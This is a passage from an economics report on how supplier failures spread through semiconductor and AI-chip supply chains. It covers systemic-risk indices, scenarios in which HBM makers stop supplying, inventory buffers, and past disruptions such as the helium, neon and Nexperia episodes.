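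*Y* = (Σ ωᵢ *A*ᵢ^((θ−1)/θ))^(θ/(θ−1))

where ωᵢ is each good's initial share of sales. If workers can move freely, it becomes

*Y* = (Σ ωᵢ *A*ᵢ^(θ−1))^(1/(θ−1))

Suppose that one good accounts for 1 percent of sales and its productivity halves. The formulas give these losses of total output:

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers can't move | Workers move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
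| 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% |

A lack of substitutes is therefore not enough to cause a large loss. If inputs must be used in fixed proportions but workers can change jobs, people move into making the scarce good and the economy loses only 1 percent of its output, compared with half if they can't move. Advanced chips are close to the second case for at least a year or two, because extra workers can't make more chips without a fab, and IT之家 reports that the main new memory fabs won't start production until 2028.

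Baqaee and Farhi add that these large effects mostly apply to whole industries. Firms within an industry can usually replace one another, so losing a single firm reduces output less. ASML is an exception because it is the only company that makes EUV machines.

### Losses in the short run and the long run

Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, try to explain why losing an input can reduce output by more than its share of the economy suggests. They quote a 2013 speech in which the economist Larry Summers imagined economists explaining that electricity is only 4 percent of the economy, so losing 80 percent of it could reduce output by no more than about 3 percent. They argue that assuming poor substitutes isn't enough to account for larger losses, because the usual models still let prices adjust until every market clears. A carmaker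 that loses a custom chip can't fix the problem in the first few months by paying more, so it builds fewer cars and some of its workers have nothing to do.

Elliott and Jackson distinguish four time horizons. In the short run, suppliers, prices, workers and production methods are all fixed. In the medium run, prices adjust and goods can go to different buyers. Workers can change jobs in the long run, and firms can adopt other production methods in the very long run.

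To find the short-run loss, they start from normal production and cut the output of the supplier that has failed. It divides what is left among its customers in the usual proportions, so everyone loses the same percentage. Each customer's output then falls in line with its scarcest input:

new output = normal output × the smallest value of (amount received ÷ normal amount) among its inputs

The customers pass their own shortages on in the same way, and the calculation repeats until nothing changes. If a fraction *q* of an input disappears, the results at the two extremes are

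short-run loss ≤ *q* × value of all final goods whose supply chains use the input

long-run loss ≈ *q* × spending on the input

Hulten's theorem again gives the long-run loss. Elliott and Jackson illustrate how this differs from the short-run loss with a 5 percent shortage of integrated circuits. The long-run loss is about $25 billion, which is 5 percent of the $500 billion market for the circuits. The short-run loss is up to $250 billion, because the final goods that contain the circuits are worth around $5 trillion.

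The short-run loss reaches this upper limit if the shortage affects every maker of the input and all producers of a good need the same inputs. The loss is smaller if some makers are unaffected or some producers don't need the missing input. Location matters because if all the makers are in one country, an earthquake or export ban there affects the entire industry.

Two inputs can rank differently in the short run and the long run. Ajinomoto's insulating film costs very little compared with HBM, so HBM matters far more in the long run. But the film goes into the substrates under both AI chips and other high-performance chips, so more final goods depend on it. In the short run, losing all the film would do at least as much damage as losing all the HBM. Elliott and Jackson reach a similar general conclusion, that losing upstream inputs tends to do more harm in the short run because they reach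 more products, while losing downstream inputs tends to do more harm in the long run because they cost more.

The weakest assumption is that every customer loses the same percentage. When prices can move, scarce inputs go to whoever values them most. In 2024 and 2025, AI chip designers could outbid phone makers for leading-edge wafers, so much of the damage from a wafer shortage would have fallen on phones. Rerouting would help less in an HBM shortage because HBM is mainly used in AI chips. In Elliott and Jackson's model, rerouting doesn't help at all if the shortage is industry-wide, the input goes into only one final product, and every producer makes that product in the same way.

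### The Economic Systemic Risk Index, step by step

Elliott and Jackson mostly work with small invented networks. In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021), Diem, Borsos and colleagues apply a similar idea to real firms. They use value-added tax records to reconstruct who sold to whom among 91,595 Hungarian companies in 2017. For each company, they calculate an Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI), the fraction of the network's output that would be lost if the company failed.

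*Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) applies the index to Ecuador and writes it in terms of losses, which makes it easier to follow. Let ψⱼ be the fraction of firm *j*'s capacity that the initial shock destroys, so that ψⱼ is 1 for a firm that stops completely and 0 for one that the shock doesn't affect directly.

The next step is to measure how much each customer depends on each supplier. *W*ᵢⱼ is the value of what firm *i* sells to firm *j*. The dependence, Λᵢⱼ, has a different denominator for essential and non-essential inputs:

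essential: Λᵢⱼ = *W*ᵢⱼ ÷ *j*'s purchases of that product from all suppliers

non-essential: Λᵢⱼ = *W*ᵢⱼ ÷ *j*'s purchases of everything

Suppose a company buys a product from a single supplier, and the product makes up 1 percent of the company's purchases. If the product is essential, Λ is 1 and losing it could stop the company. If it isn't essential, Λ is 0.01.

Customers may be able to replace a failed supplier. Diem and colleagues had no data on spare capacity, so they estimated this from market shares:

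σᵢ = the smaller of 1 and *s*ᵢ ÷ Σ *s*ₖ(1 − *x*ₖ)

Here *s* is a firm's normal sales and *x* is the fraction of its output it has lost through shortages. The sum covers every maker of the same product, so it measures how much of the industry is still working. If a firm with market share *m* fails and its rivals are unaffected, σ is *m* ÷ (1 − *m*), which is 0.11 for a firm with 10 percent of the market and 0.49 for one with 33 percent. At 50 percent or above, σ is 1 and the index treats the lost output as irreplaceable, because the remaining firms would have to at least double their output to replace it.

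If ten equal suppliers of an essential chemical have the same customers and one supplier fails, those customers lose 10 percent of their output in Elliott and Jackson's short run, when nobody can find another source. In the index, the loss is 0.10 × 0.11, or about 1 percent.

The shortage then spreads downstream. A customer's loss is the largest of three numbers:

*x*ⱼ = max(worst shortage of an essential input, combined shortage of non-essential inputs, ψⱼ)

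The shortage of an essential input is the sum of Λᵢⱼ × σᵢ × *x*ᵢ over all its suppliers. Non-essential inputs are grouped together, with one sum over all their suppliers. Among essential inputs, only the largest shortage counts, because a factory missing half its steel and half its glass can still make half its products.

Lost demand spreads upstream in a separate calculation. A supplier loses sales in proportion to how much it sold to the customers that have cut production:

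*x*ⱼ = max(Σ (*W*ⱼᵢ ÷ *s*ⱼ) × *x*ᵢ, ψⱼ)

In this formula, *j* is the supplier and *i* its customer. Both calculations repeat until no firm's output changes by more than 1 percent. The index takes the larger of the upstream and downstream losses for each firm and weights it by sales:

ESRI = Σ *s*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ÷ Σ *s*ⱼ

In Hungary, 32 firms had almost the same score, about 0.23, meaning that the failure of any one of them would affect about 23 percent of the network's output. Only 165 firms scored above 0.01. Most of the 32 depend on one another so closely that if one stops, the others do too. About a third of the 32 are critical suppliers to those firms, and some of these suppliers are small. The 32 firms differ in size by a factor of up to 10,000, which is strong evidence against ranking suppliers by sales.

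The result depends heavily on which inputs count as essential. Diem and colleagues assumed that manufacturers need all their physical inputs but can do without services for a while. The top group grew to 66 firms, with scores of about 0.42, when they made every input essential for every firm, and disappeared when they made none essential. Fialkowski and colleagues instead used a survey of industry experts, which is better but still classifies whole industries rather than particular products.

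Diem and colleagues also tested whether a table of industries would have worked as well as data on firms. They simulated a loss of 18 percent of the output of Hungary's electronic components industry in three ways: by cutting every firm equally, by stopping one firm completely, and by cutting a different firm's output by 59 percent. The damage to other industries differed greatly each time. Most pairs of component makers had no customer industry in common, so it mattered a great deal which one failed. This is a good reason to prefer data on firms to the input-output tables that economists use for countries.

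Diem and colleagues identified products by industry code, which is a problem for AI chips because processors and memory chips are both coded as electronic components. The index treats suppliers with the same code as interchangeable. If processor dies and memory each made up half of what an accelerator maker bought under that code, the index would estimate that losing every memory supplier would cut the maker's output by at most half, but it actually couldn't ship anything. SK hynix would also look much easier to replace than it is, because its share of all electronic components is far smaller than its share of HBM. The Hungarian and Ecuadorian data also leave out foreign suppliers, so no one could use them to trace a Korean memory stack to a Taiwanese packaging plant.

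### When several firms fail together

An earthquake or an export ban can stop several suppliers at once. Fialkowski and colleagues measured how much worse this is than separate failures, using tax data on 86,385 firms in Ecuador in 2015. They define an amplification factor:

α = ESRI if the firms fail together ÷ sum of their ESRIs if each fails alone

If α is 1, the loss when two firms fail together equals the sum of their separate losses. For one pair of firms, α was 257. Their separate scores added up to 0.0036, but their joint failure wiped out 94 percent of the network's output.

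One firm in that pair was a small supplier of an essential input to a company whose failure would bring down much of the economy. The other was a large firm in the same industry as the small supplier. Under the index's assumptions, other firms would replace most of what the small supplier sold if it failed alone. If the large firm failed too, much less capacity was left to replace those sales, so almost the full shortage reached the small supplier's customer.

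Market shares alone don't reveal such pairs. In a smaller network around Ecuador's seafood industry, the failure of a cargo-handling firm with 33 percent of its market caused a loss of 6.5 percent, and the failure of one with 5 percent caused a loss of 0.2 percent. When both failed, the loss was 35 percent. When the two largest cargo handlers failed together, it was only 6.7 percent. The two firms can also be in different industries. In 17 of the 32 most destructive pairs, the failures combined because both damaged a third industry further downstream.

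Strong amplification is rare. Of two million random pairs of firms, 0.14 percent had an amplification factor above 4, and across all pairs the loss from a joint failure averaged 0.71 percent more than the sum of the losses from separate failures. But real disasters don't hit firms at random, and neighbouring suppliers of the same product are the kind of pair to worry about.

The factor of 257 comes from a model, though, and the model can give extreme results. It implies that losing any one of 64 firms could eliminate more than 80 percent of Ecuador's output, which is hard to believe. Fialkowski and colleagues note that the model has no inventories and no prices, so a critical company can't outbid others for a scarce input. They suggest treating losses that build up slowly as upper limits. The more believable finding is that a supplier can look harmless only because another firm could replace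 it.

Losses from separate suppliers can also overlap. If accelerator makers lost half their HBM and half their packaging capacity, they could still make half as many accelerators as before, the same as if they had lost only the HBM. It would be wrong to add the two losses together and conclude that production would stop.

### If the largest HBM maker stopped

HBM is a good test of these methods because the arithmetic is short and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. SK hynix had 57 percent of the market by revenue at the end of 2025. Suppose it stops supplying HBM completely, and that it had also supplied 57 percent of the memory stacks accelerator makers receive. Suppose too that nobody has inventories, rivals can't expand, and every buyer loses the same percentage of its supply.

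If HBM is essential, the dependence on SK hynix is 0.57. SK hynix has more than half the market, so σ is 1, and accelerator output falls by 57 percent if the company stops supplying, regardless of what the memory costs.

If HBM is instead one substitutable input among many, the loss depends on its share of costs. With an assumed share of 20 percent, accelerator output falls by

0.57 × 0.20 = 0.114, or 11.4 percent

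Reclassifying HBM as substitutable cuts the loss by four-fifths. The 20 percent figure is only an illustration. If HBM makes up about two-thirds of component costs, as Epoch AI estimates, the loss would be 38 percent. A modeler who treated HBM as substitutable would therefore get a different answer every time memory prices changed, even if accelerators still needed the same amount of memory.

For the first few months, 57 percent is the better estimate of lost output, because an accelerator can't work without its memory and buying more processor dies doesn't help. A smaller loss becomes more plausible over time, as designers change how much memory their products need and other suppliers build more capacity.

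SK hynix's share has since fallen to 50 percent. The table shows the percentage of accelerator output lost, recalculated with market shares from the second quarter of 2026.

| Who stops | Essential; rivals expand as the index assumes | Essential; rivals have no spare capacity | Substitutable, 20% of cost; no spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Samsung | 16 | 33 | 7 |
| Micron | 4 | 18 | 4 |
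| SK hynix and Samsung | 83 | 83 | 17 |

The index gives small losses for Samsung and Micron because it assumes that rivals can replace part of what they supplied. It uses market share, which measures how large a gap rivals would have to fill but not whether they have the spare capacity to fill it. All three suppliers have sold out, and Herald Business reports that analysts think demand for memory in general has also outgrown what the three can supply. If rivals have no spare capacity, losing Micron would reduce accelerator output by 18 percent, more than four times the index's figure.

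If both Korean companies failed, 83 percent of output would be lost in both columns. In the first column, that is 17 percentage points more than the sum of their separate losses. Fialkowski and colleagues found the same kind of amplification, but theirs was much stronger. In the second column, the joint loss equals the sum of the separate losses, because rivals have no spare capacity that a second failure could remove.

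An average also doesn't show which chip designers would lose the most output. According to IT之家, Counterpoint's analysts think SK hynix had the advantage in HBM3E, while customers have responded well to Samsung's newer HBM4. If SK hynix stopped supplying HBM, a designer whose chips use HBM3E would probably lose more than the average, while one that had moved to Samsung's HBM4 might lose very little. The same analysts expect Samsung to have the largest share of HBM in 2027, so Samsung may soon be the supplier whose loss would do the most damage.

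Upstream suppliers would also lose orders. If accelerator output fell by 57 percent, orders for CoWoS packaging would fall by nearly as much, because AI chips use most of it. Orders for leading-edge wafers would fall by only about 6 percent (0.57 × 0.11) if accelerators used 11 percent of them. TSMC could probably sell many of those wafers to phone makers, but the index doesn't account for this.

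### How long buyers can hold out

None of these calculations accounts for time. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) does so with two measures developed and tested at Ford. Time-to-recover is how long a supplier's site needs to return to full operation after a disruption. Time-to-survive is how long the company can carry on without any loss if that site stops, using its inventories and other sources of supply. According to Supply Chain Dive, time-to-survive should be longer than time-to-recover at every site in a resilient supply chain.

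The Ford model removes one site at a time for as long as that site would take to recover. It then searches for the best response, such as moving inventory, using another supplier, or stopping the plants that make the least profitable cars. The remaining loss is the site's performance impact. The model assumes that managers respond perfectly, whereas Elliott and Jackson's short-run case assumes that they can hardly respond at all. The actual loss should usually fall between the two estimates.

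In one run of the model, which covered 4,534 sites, a stoppage would have no effect on Ford's production at 2,773 sites and a very large effect at 408. Some of the largest exposures were to suppliers that Ford spent relatively little on and didn't consider strategic. Like many large manufacturers, Ford had been focusing its attention on a few suppliers of expensive components.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues also worried that suppliers would overestimate how quickly they could recover. Time-to-survive helps because a company can calculate it without their estimates. If Ford could last 20 weeks without a part and the supplier promised to recover in two, it would hardly matter if the promise was wrong by a month. But Ford needed to question the supplier closely if it could last only three days. For many suppliers, the time-to-survive was less than a week.

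Simchi-Levi used the same measures in February 2020 to predict when companies would run out of parts because of COVID-19. According to Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), he and a colleague expected the worst disruption in mid-March, and news reports that month described widespread factory shutdowns. This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the measures work, because the account comes from his current employer and some plants may have closed to protect their workers rather than for lack of parts.

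Inventories change the HBM example considerably. If a fraction *q* of supply stops for *T* weeks, and buyers hold enough memory for *I* weeks of normal production, then

time-to-survive = *I* ÷ *q*

lost output, in weeks of normal production = *q* × *T* − *I*, or zero if this is negative

Suppose that buyers hold enough HBM for six weeks of normal production and SK hynix stops for 26 weeks. The other suppliers keep delivering 43 percent of the usual amount, so the inventory lasts 10.5 weeks rather than six. The stoppage removes 14.8 weeks of supply (57 percent of 26), and the inventory replaces six of them. Accelerator makers therefore lose 8.8 weeks of production, or about a third, compared with 57 percent if they had no inventory. The six weeks are an assumption, since companies rarely publish how much HBM they hold.

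If a fire destroyed SK hynix's plants, a six-week stock of memory would make little difference. Most of the fabs that memory makers are already planning won't open until 2028, and a replacement started today would presumably open later. Time-to-recover therefore depends on the cause of the stoppage as well as the supplier.

Work in progress also acts as inventory. If TSMC's fabs stopped but its packaging plants kept working, finished accelerators could keep coming out for up to about 16 weeks, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the time between making the logic dies and shipping the product. A stoppage at the packaging plants would cut shipments much sooner, so someone who watched only shipments might wrongly conclude that losing the fabs was less serious.

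### Machines, spare parts and service

The delay between a supplier stopping and output falling is longest for machines, because a fab can keep running the ones it already has. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines tomorrow, chipmakers would at first lose only the extra output that new machines would have allowed.

Suppose that chipmakers planned to expand EUV capacity by 20 percent a year and had to stop. After *t* years, the shortfall from planned capacity would be

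1 − 1 ÷ 1.2^*t*

The loss would be 17 percent after one year, 31 percent after two and 42 percent after three. It would take more than four and a half years to reach the 57 percent that accelerator makers could lose almost immediately without SK hynix. This simple calculation leaves out machines already awaiting installation, which would delay the effect further, and any improvement in how many wafers the existing machines can process.

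Losing spare parts and service would cut output sooner because it would affect machines that are already working. If 5 percent of the working machines broke down each month and only their maker could repair them, about a quarter would be idle after six months and 46 percent after a year. The real failure rate may be quite different, and stocks of parts would postpone the losses. But because a fab needs every kind of machine, a shortage of parts for one kind could idle all the others.

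Most of the methods handle suppliers of machines badly. Input-output tables leave ASML out of chip production. Tax records can lead to the opposite mistake, because they don't distinguish the sale of a machine from any other sale. If the risk index treated lithography machines as an essential input that a chipmaker bought only from ASML, it could show the chipmaker stopping as soon as ASML did, as though machines were used up like chemicals. A better estimate would treat ASML as two suppliers, one that sells additional capacity and one that keeps existing capacity running, with a separate time-to-survive for each.

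## What actual disruptions show about the measures

Actual disruptions show how much output buyers lose when a supplier stops, so they can test both the rankings and the models. Since 2011, buyers have lost much more output in some disruptions, and much less in others, than the simplest prediction, which is a loss proportional to the failed supplier's market share.

### Earthquakes and storms

Natural disasters make good tests because they disrupt suppliers for reasons unrelated to business conditions. The four prefectures hit hardest by the Japanese earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 produced 4.6 percent of the country's output. Growth there fell by 2.2 percentage points, so based on their share of output alone, national growth should have fallen by about 0.1 points (0.046 × 2.2). It actually fell by about 0.43 points.

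Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced how far the damage spread using a credit agency's records of who supplied whom, which cover about half of Japan's firms. Direct customers of the stricken firms lost 3.8 percentage points of sales growth compared with firms further away in the network, direct suppliers lost 3.1, and customers' customers lost 2.8. Their model put the loss of GDP growth at 0.47 percentage points. When they removed the links between firms inside and outside the disaster area, the loss fell to 0.21, so those links accounted for more than half of the estimated loss.

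Those figures are averages over all kinds of supplier. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) used 30 years of major natural disasters in the United States to study which suppliers matter. When a disaster hit one of a company's suppliers, the company's sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, although these suppliers provided only a small share of what their customers bought. Sales didn't rise above normal afterwards, which suggests that the companies never made up the lost sales.

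The drop was significant only when the supplier's product was hard to get elsewhere. Barrot and Sauvagnat judged this by the supplier's research spending, its patents and whether it sold standardised goods. For every dollar of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. The data mostly cover suppliers that depend on one or two big customers, because American companies have to name only customers that account for more than a tenth of their sales. But a check with a different set of supplier-customer links gave similar results. This is good evidence for ranking suppliers by how hard they are to replace rather than by size.

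### Concentrated inputs whose loss did little harm

Japan's 2019 controls on chemical exports to South Korea did little lasting damage, and South Korea's chip exports were back at about their 2018 peak by 2021. Reserves and new sources limited the harm from the hydrogen fluoride controls. The episode did little to test South Korea's dependence on Japanese photoresist, because Japan only required licences for it and approved the first shipment within about five weeks. Japan's 90 percent share of photoresist may therefore have been as great a risk as it appeared.

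Neon supply came closer to being cut off. Neon is used in the lasers of the lithography machines that print a chip's coarser layers. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, stopped production. Reuters reported at the time that they made about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Prices rose sharply, but no major chipmaker reported halting production. Chipmakers had stocks, and many had started looking for other suppliers after Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 caused an earlier price spike. Large steelworks can recover neon as a by-product, and the South Korean steelmaker POSCO had already begun to do so.

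China has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023. It banned sales of both metals to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. Gallium's near-maximum concentration score in Akimitsu's figures would have predicted serious trouble. Rabobank's *Network effects of a shock to the semiconductor industry*, written just after China announced the controls, ranked 3,015 national industries by eigenvector centrality. This network measure gives an industry a high score if it trades heavily with other high-scoring industries. Electronics ranked high in the main chipmaking countries, and Rabobank also expected trouble, concluding that the restrictions would probably spill over into other parts of the economy.

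There is little sign that China's export restrictions on gallium and germanium disrupted chip production. Gallium prices outside China rose sharply, but no large chipmaker announced a stoppage. In 2024, economists at the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete ban on exports of both metals would cost the United States $3.4 billion of GDP, or about 0.01 percent. Rabobank's method couldn't distinguish gallium from any other input, and its ranking would have been the same if China had restricted copper. The OECD tables it used don't list semiconductors as a separate industry, so Rabobank combined electronics, electrical equipment and machinery.

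The war in Iran caused a much larger loss of supply in 2026. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers during etching, and there is no practical substitute. Qatar produced about 30 percent of the world's helium until Iranian attacks stopped its main gas complex and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked shipments. Taiwan looked especially exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nearly 88 percent of Taiwan's rare-gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. Qatar's share alone gives a concentration score of more than 7,700.

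Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026), published in April, was more accurate than the many predictions of a crisis, since it didn't expect an immediate threat to production. In March, Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, had reported that shortages would start to cause problems within a few weeks, and Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* said that fabs would be affected within weeks.

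*Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru) says that by late June, TSMC expected no significant impact and two large European chipmakers had reported none. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) found at the end of July that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions.

The main reason was that other buyers got less helium. Chipmakers use only about a quarter of the world's helium, and it costs them so little compared with what they earn that they can outbid almost anyone. About 70 percent of the world's normal supply was still available, nearly three times what chipmakers need. Airgas, an American supplier, told one customer that it would deliver at most half the usual amount, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. A model that cuts every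 buyer's supply by the same percentage would have predicted a 30 percent cut for chipmakers.

Storage also helped. In 2025 the gas company Linde opened a cavern in Texas that can hold about 85 million cubic metres of helium. Chipmakers use roughly 48 million of the about 190 million cubic metres the world produces each year, so a full cavern would last them well over a year.

The shortage continues. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported in November that one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, had restricted deliveries. Repairs in Qatar could take up to five years, though the damage itself accounts for only 14 percent of the country's annual exports. Asian chipmakers have meanwhile largely replaced Qatari helium with American helium, so Wang warns of a new concentration of supply. The US government sold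 its own helium reserve in 2024.

### Ordinary parts that stopped car plants

Carmakers had the opposite experience from 2020 to 2023. They cut their chip orders when the pandemic began, and by the time car sales recovered, chipmakers had given the capacity to electronics companies. Deccan Herald reported that a fire at a plant of the Japanese chipmaker Renesas and power cuts in Texas then made the shortage worse. Elliott and Jackson note that some of the missing chips normally sell for a few cents each. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that carmakers lost production of 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue in 2021.

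Neither market shares nor sales would have pointed to the car chip shortage. Several companies made car chips, so concentration was moderate, and cars brought in only about 3 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2020. Neither measure showed that the suppliers had no spare capacity. Carmakers coped by leaving out features such as heated seats, saving chips for their most profitable models and dealing with chipmakers directly. The shortage still lasted a long time, and Fortune (2022) was reporting production cuts in September 2022.

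Company accounts don't show the damage clearly either. Honda's *Consolidated Financial Summary for the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2022* attributes that year's fall in car sales to the chip shortage. Sales fell by about 10 percent, from 4.55 million cars to 4.07 million, but operating profit rose by 32 percent. Honda credits lower costs, favourable exchange rates and smaller sales incentives, and incentives are easier to cut when cars are scarce.

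The dispute over Nexperia in late 2025 is a cleaner test because it involved one supplier. Nexperia makes simple parts such as diodes and transistors. It fabricated wafers in Europe and sent many of them to China for assembly and testing. Its Dongguan plant had 70 percent of that capacity. After the Dutch government intervened in the company, China banned exports of certain finished parts, and the European head office stopped sending wafers to the Chinese unit because of unpaid bills.

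Hazarika (2025), an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, put Nexperia's share of the world market for such parts in cars at about 5 percent by revenue, but much higher by number of parts. Malay Mail (2025) cites a German newspaper's figure of 49 percent of the electronic components in European cars, which is hard to interpret but can't be a share of revenue. A 5 percent share adds only 25 points to a concentration index. If the parts are essential and rivals can expand as the Economic Systemic Risk Index assumes, the expected loss of output is about 0.3 percent (0.05 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95).

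Hazarika expected carmakers to switch fairly easily, because five large competitors sell equivalents of Nexperia's parts. But a new part has to pass safety tests in every control unit that uses it. European Rubber Journal's *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage* reports that ACEA, the European carmakers' association, said stocks would last only a few weeks, while approving new suppliers and building up their production would take several months. S&P Global Mobility's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* examined teardowns of about 100 vehicles and found dozens to hundreds of Nexperia chips in each one. Deutsche Bank forecast that German car production would fall by 10 percent, or by 30 percent at worst.

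The damage varied by carmaker. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico in late October and expected chip shortages to reduce its North American sales by about 110,000 cars, according to SemiMedia. That is 3 percent of the 3.62 million cars it had planned to sell worldwide. Honda cut that forecast by a further 170,000, but Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) gives weak Asian demand as another reason for the cut. Chiang and Hsiao's *Nexperia chip disruption forces Honda and Nissan to cut production* reports that Nissan planned to make about 900 fewer vehicles at one plant and that Toyota was unaffected.

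World production of light vehicles still grew by 3 percent in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility's *E/E & Semiconductor Service dataset* (2025), which forecast no major disruption from the dispute. The risk index's low figure was therefore about right for the industry but about ten times too low for Honda. China dropped its export curbs in early November, as Just Auto reported, after carmakers had gone only about a month without new supplies. We don't know what would have happened if everyone's stocks had run out.

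Nexperia's Chinese unit has since found other wafers. In March, Evertiq's *Nexperia dispute deepens as China unit launches independent chip production* (2026) reported that the unit was making several of the same parts on larger wafers from an unnamed source. By September, the unit had largely rebuilt its supply chain, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

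Carmakers' alternatives, however, have got worse. In November 2026, Nexperia's interim chief executive called the company "totally oversubscribed" because some competitors had moved capacity from such basic parts to AI data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). Even a supplier with 5 percent of the market is hard to replace if its competitors have no spare capacity.

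### Why shares failed as a guide

| Event | Share affected | Known loss of output | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride for South Korea, 2019 | About 70% | No lasting loss; chip exports back at about their 2018 peak by 2021 | Reserves, purification in South Korea |
| Ukrainian neon, 2022 | About half | No major chipmaker reported a stoppage | Stocks, other producers |
| Chinese gallium, from 2023 | 99%, restricted rather than cut off | No large chipmaker announced a stoppage | Small quantities, continued licences |
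| Qatari helium, 2026 | About 30% | No broad disruption | Outbidding other users, storage |
| Car chips, 2020–2023 | No single supplier | 7.7 million vehicles in 2021 | No spare capacity |
| Nexperia, 2025 | About 5% by revenue | About 110,000 sales at Honda, little worldwide | Small stocks, slow approval |

In this table, shortages did the least harm where the disrupted supplier had the largest market share. Some of these shortages probably did little harm because buyers had prepared for them. Buyers can see that a gas comes mostly from one country, so they store it and line up other sources, whereas hardly anyone thought to stockpile diodes. Governments also eased several of the restrictions before their full effects could show. The pattern therefore doesn't show that concentration is safe.

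Helium and diodes are both cheap, so the cost of the input doesn't distinguish the cases either. Helium is the same gas whoever buys it, so a chipmaker could take over supplies meant for someone else. A carmaker couldn't immediately put another company's diode into its airbag controller, even if the specifications were identical. This also helps to reconcile the car shortages with Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that losses spread from suppliers of specific inputs. A diode is a standard catalogue part, but it becomes specific once a carmaker has approved a control unit that uses it.

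### Forecasting the effect on company accounts

Hur and Samtani (2026), in *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk*, try to predict how trouble at one company will affect the accounts of others. They connect 15,186 companies through ownership links and 27,926 supplier relationships from a commercial database, then add quarterly accounts, trade flows, news events and disaster records from 2010 to 2024. A neural network uses these data to forecast changes in revenue, inventory and profitability one and two quarters ahead. It learns separately how strongly effects spread from suppliers, customers and owners, and it takes into account companies up to two links away.

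Hur and Samtani trained the model on the first 48 quarters, used the next six to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the last six, from the third quarter of 2023 to the end of 2024. The test covered 116 chip companies with complete records and at least two suppliers and two customers in the data. The table gives average errors for the new model and three of the 13 models they compared it with. PatchTST processes each company's own history in blocks of several quarters, and GraphSAGE averages information from a company's neighbours in the network.

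| Model | Uses supplier links | Revenue error, one quarter ahead | Revenue error, two quarters ahead | Profitability error, one quarter ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | No | $545 million | $692 million | 0.149 |
| PatchTST | No | $228 million | $313 million | 0.054 |
| GraphSAGE with PatchTST | Yes | $246 million | $295 million | 0.066 |
| New model | Yes | $174 million | $282 million | 0.047 |

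The new model had the lowest error on every measure. A profitability error of 0.047 means that forecasts were off by roughly 5 percent. But most of the improvement over linear regression came from processing each company's history in blocks, which doesn't require a map of the supply chain. Adding supplier links through GraphSAGE made the one-quarter forecasts worse. The new model's more detailed treatment of the links seems to help, although its new way of combining data sources may explain part of the gain. Its advantage on revenue over the best alternative fell from 24 percent at one quarter to 4 percent at two.

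These results call for caution because each model ran only once, so luck could account for the smaller differences. Hur and Samtani don't report the error from simply assuming no change, a baseline that is often hard to beat. Two of the comparison models, one with supplier links and one without, have identical two-quarter errors on all three targets, so either the links had no effect or the table contains a mistake. Measuring errors in dollars also gives the most weight to the largest companies.

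More importantly, Hur and Samtani haven't yet tested the model against specific disruptions, which they plan to do next. An accurate revenue forecast doesn't necessarily predict lost output, as Honda's profits during the chip shortage show. The model may prove useful to investors and purchasing managers, but it doesn't yet show which supplier's failure would do the most damage.

### Estimates of losing Taiwan's chips

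The disruption that most worries governments, a halt to chipmaking in Taiwan, hasn't happened, so its cost has to be estimated with models. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, estimates that if Taiwan's contract chipmakers stopped for a year, makers of electronic devices would lose $490 billion in revenue. That is more than ten times TSMC's 2020 revenue of about $45 billion, because device makers can't sell a phone without its processor. If the halt were permanent, replacing the capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion.

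The research firm Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022) considered a blockade and counted a wider range of industries that use the chips. It estimated that those industries would lose up to $1.6 trillion in revenue a year, and that well over $2 trillion in total economic activity would be at risk. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world GDP, and a blockade about 5 percent. Those figures also include lost trade with China and turmoil in financial markets, so they don't measure how much the chips matter.

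*U.S. Exposure to the Taiwanese Semiconductor Industry* (2023), by economists at the US International Trade Commission, assumes that buyers can switch to chips from elsewhere. It therefore estimates a price increase, of up to 59 percent for logic chips in the United States, rather than a halt in production. Hulten's theorem would put the economic loss from a TSMC shutdown at roughly the company's own sales, which were $45 billion in 2020.

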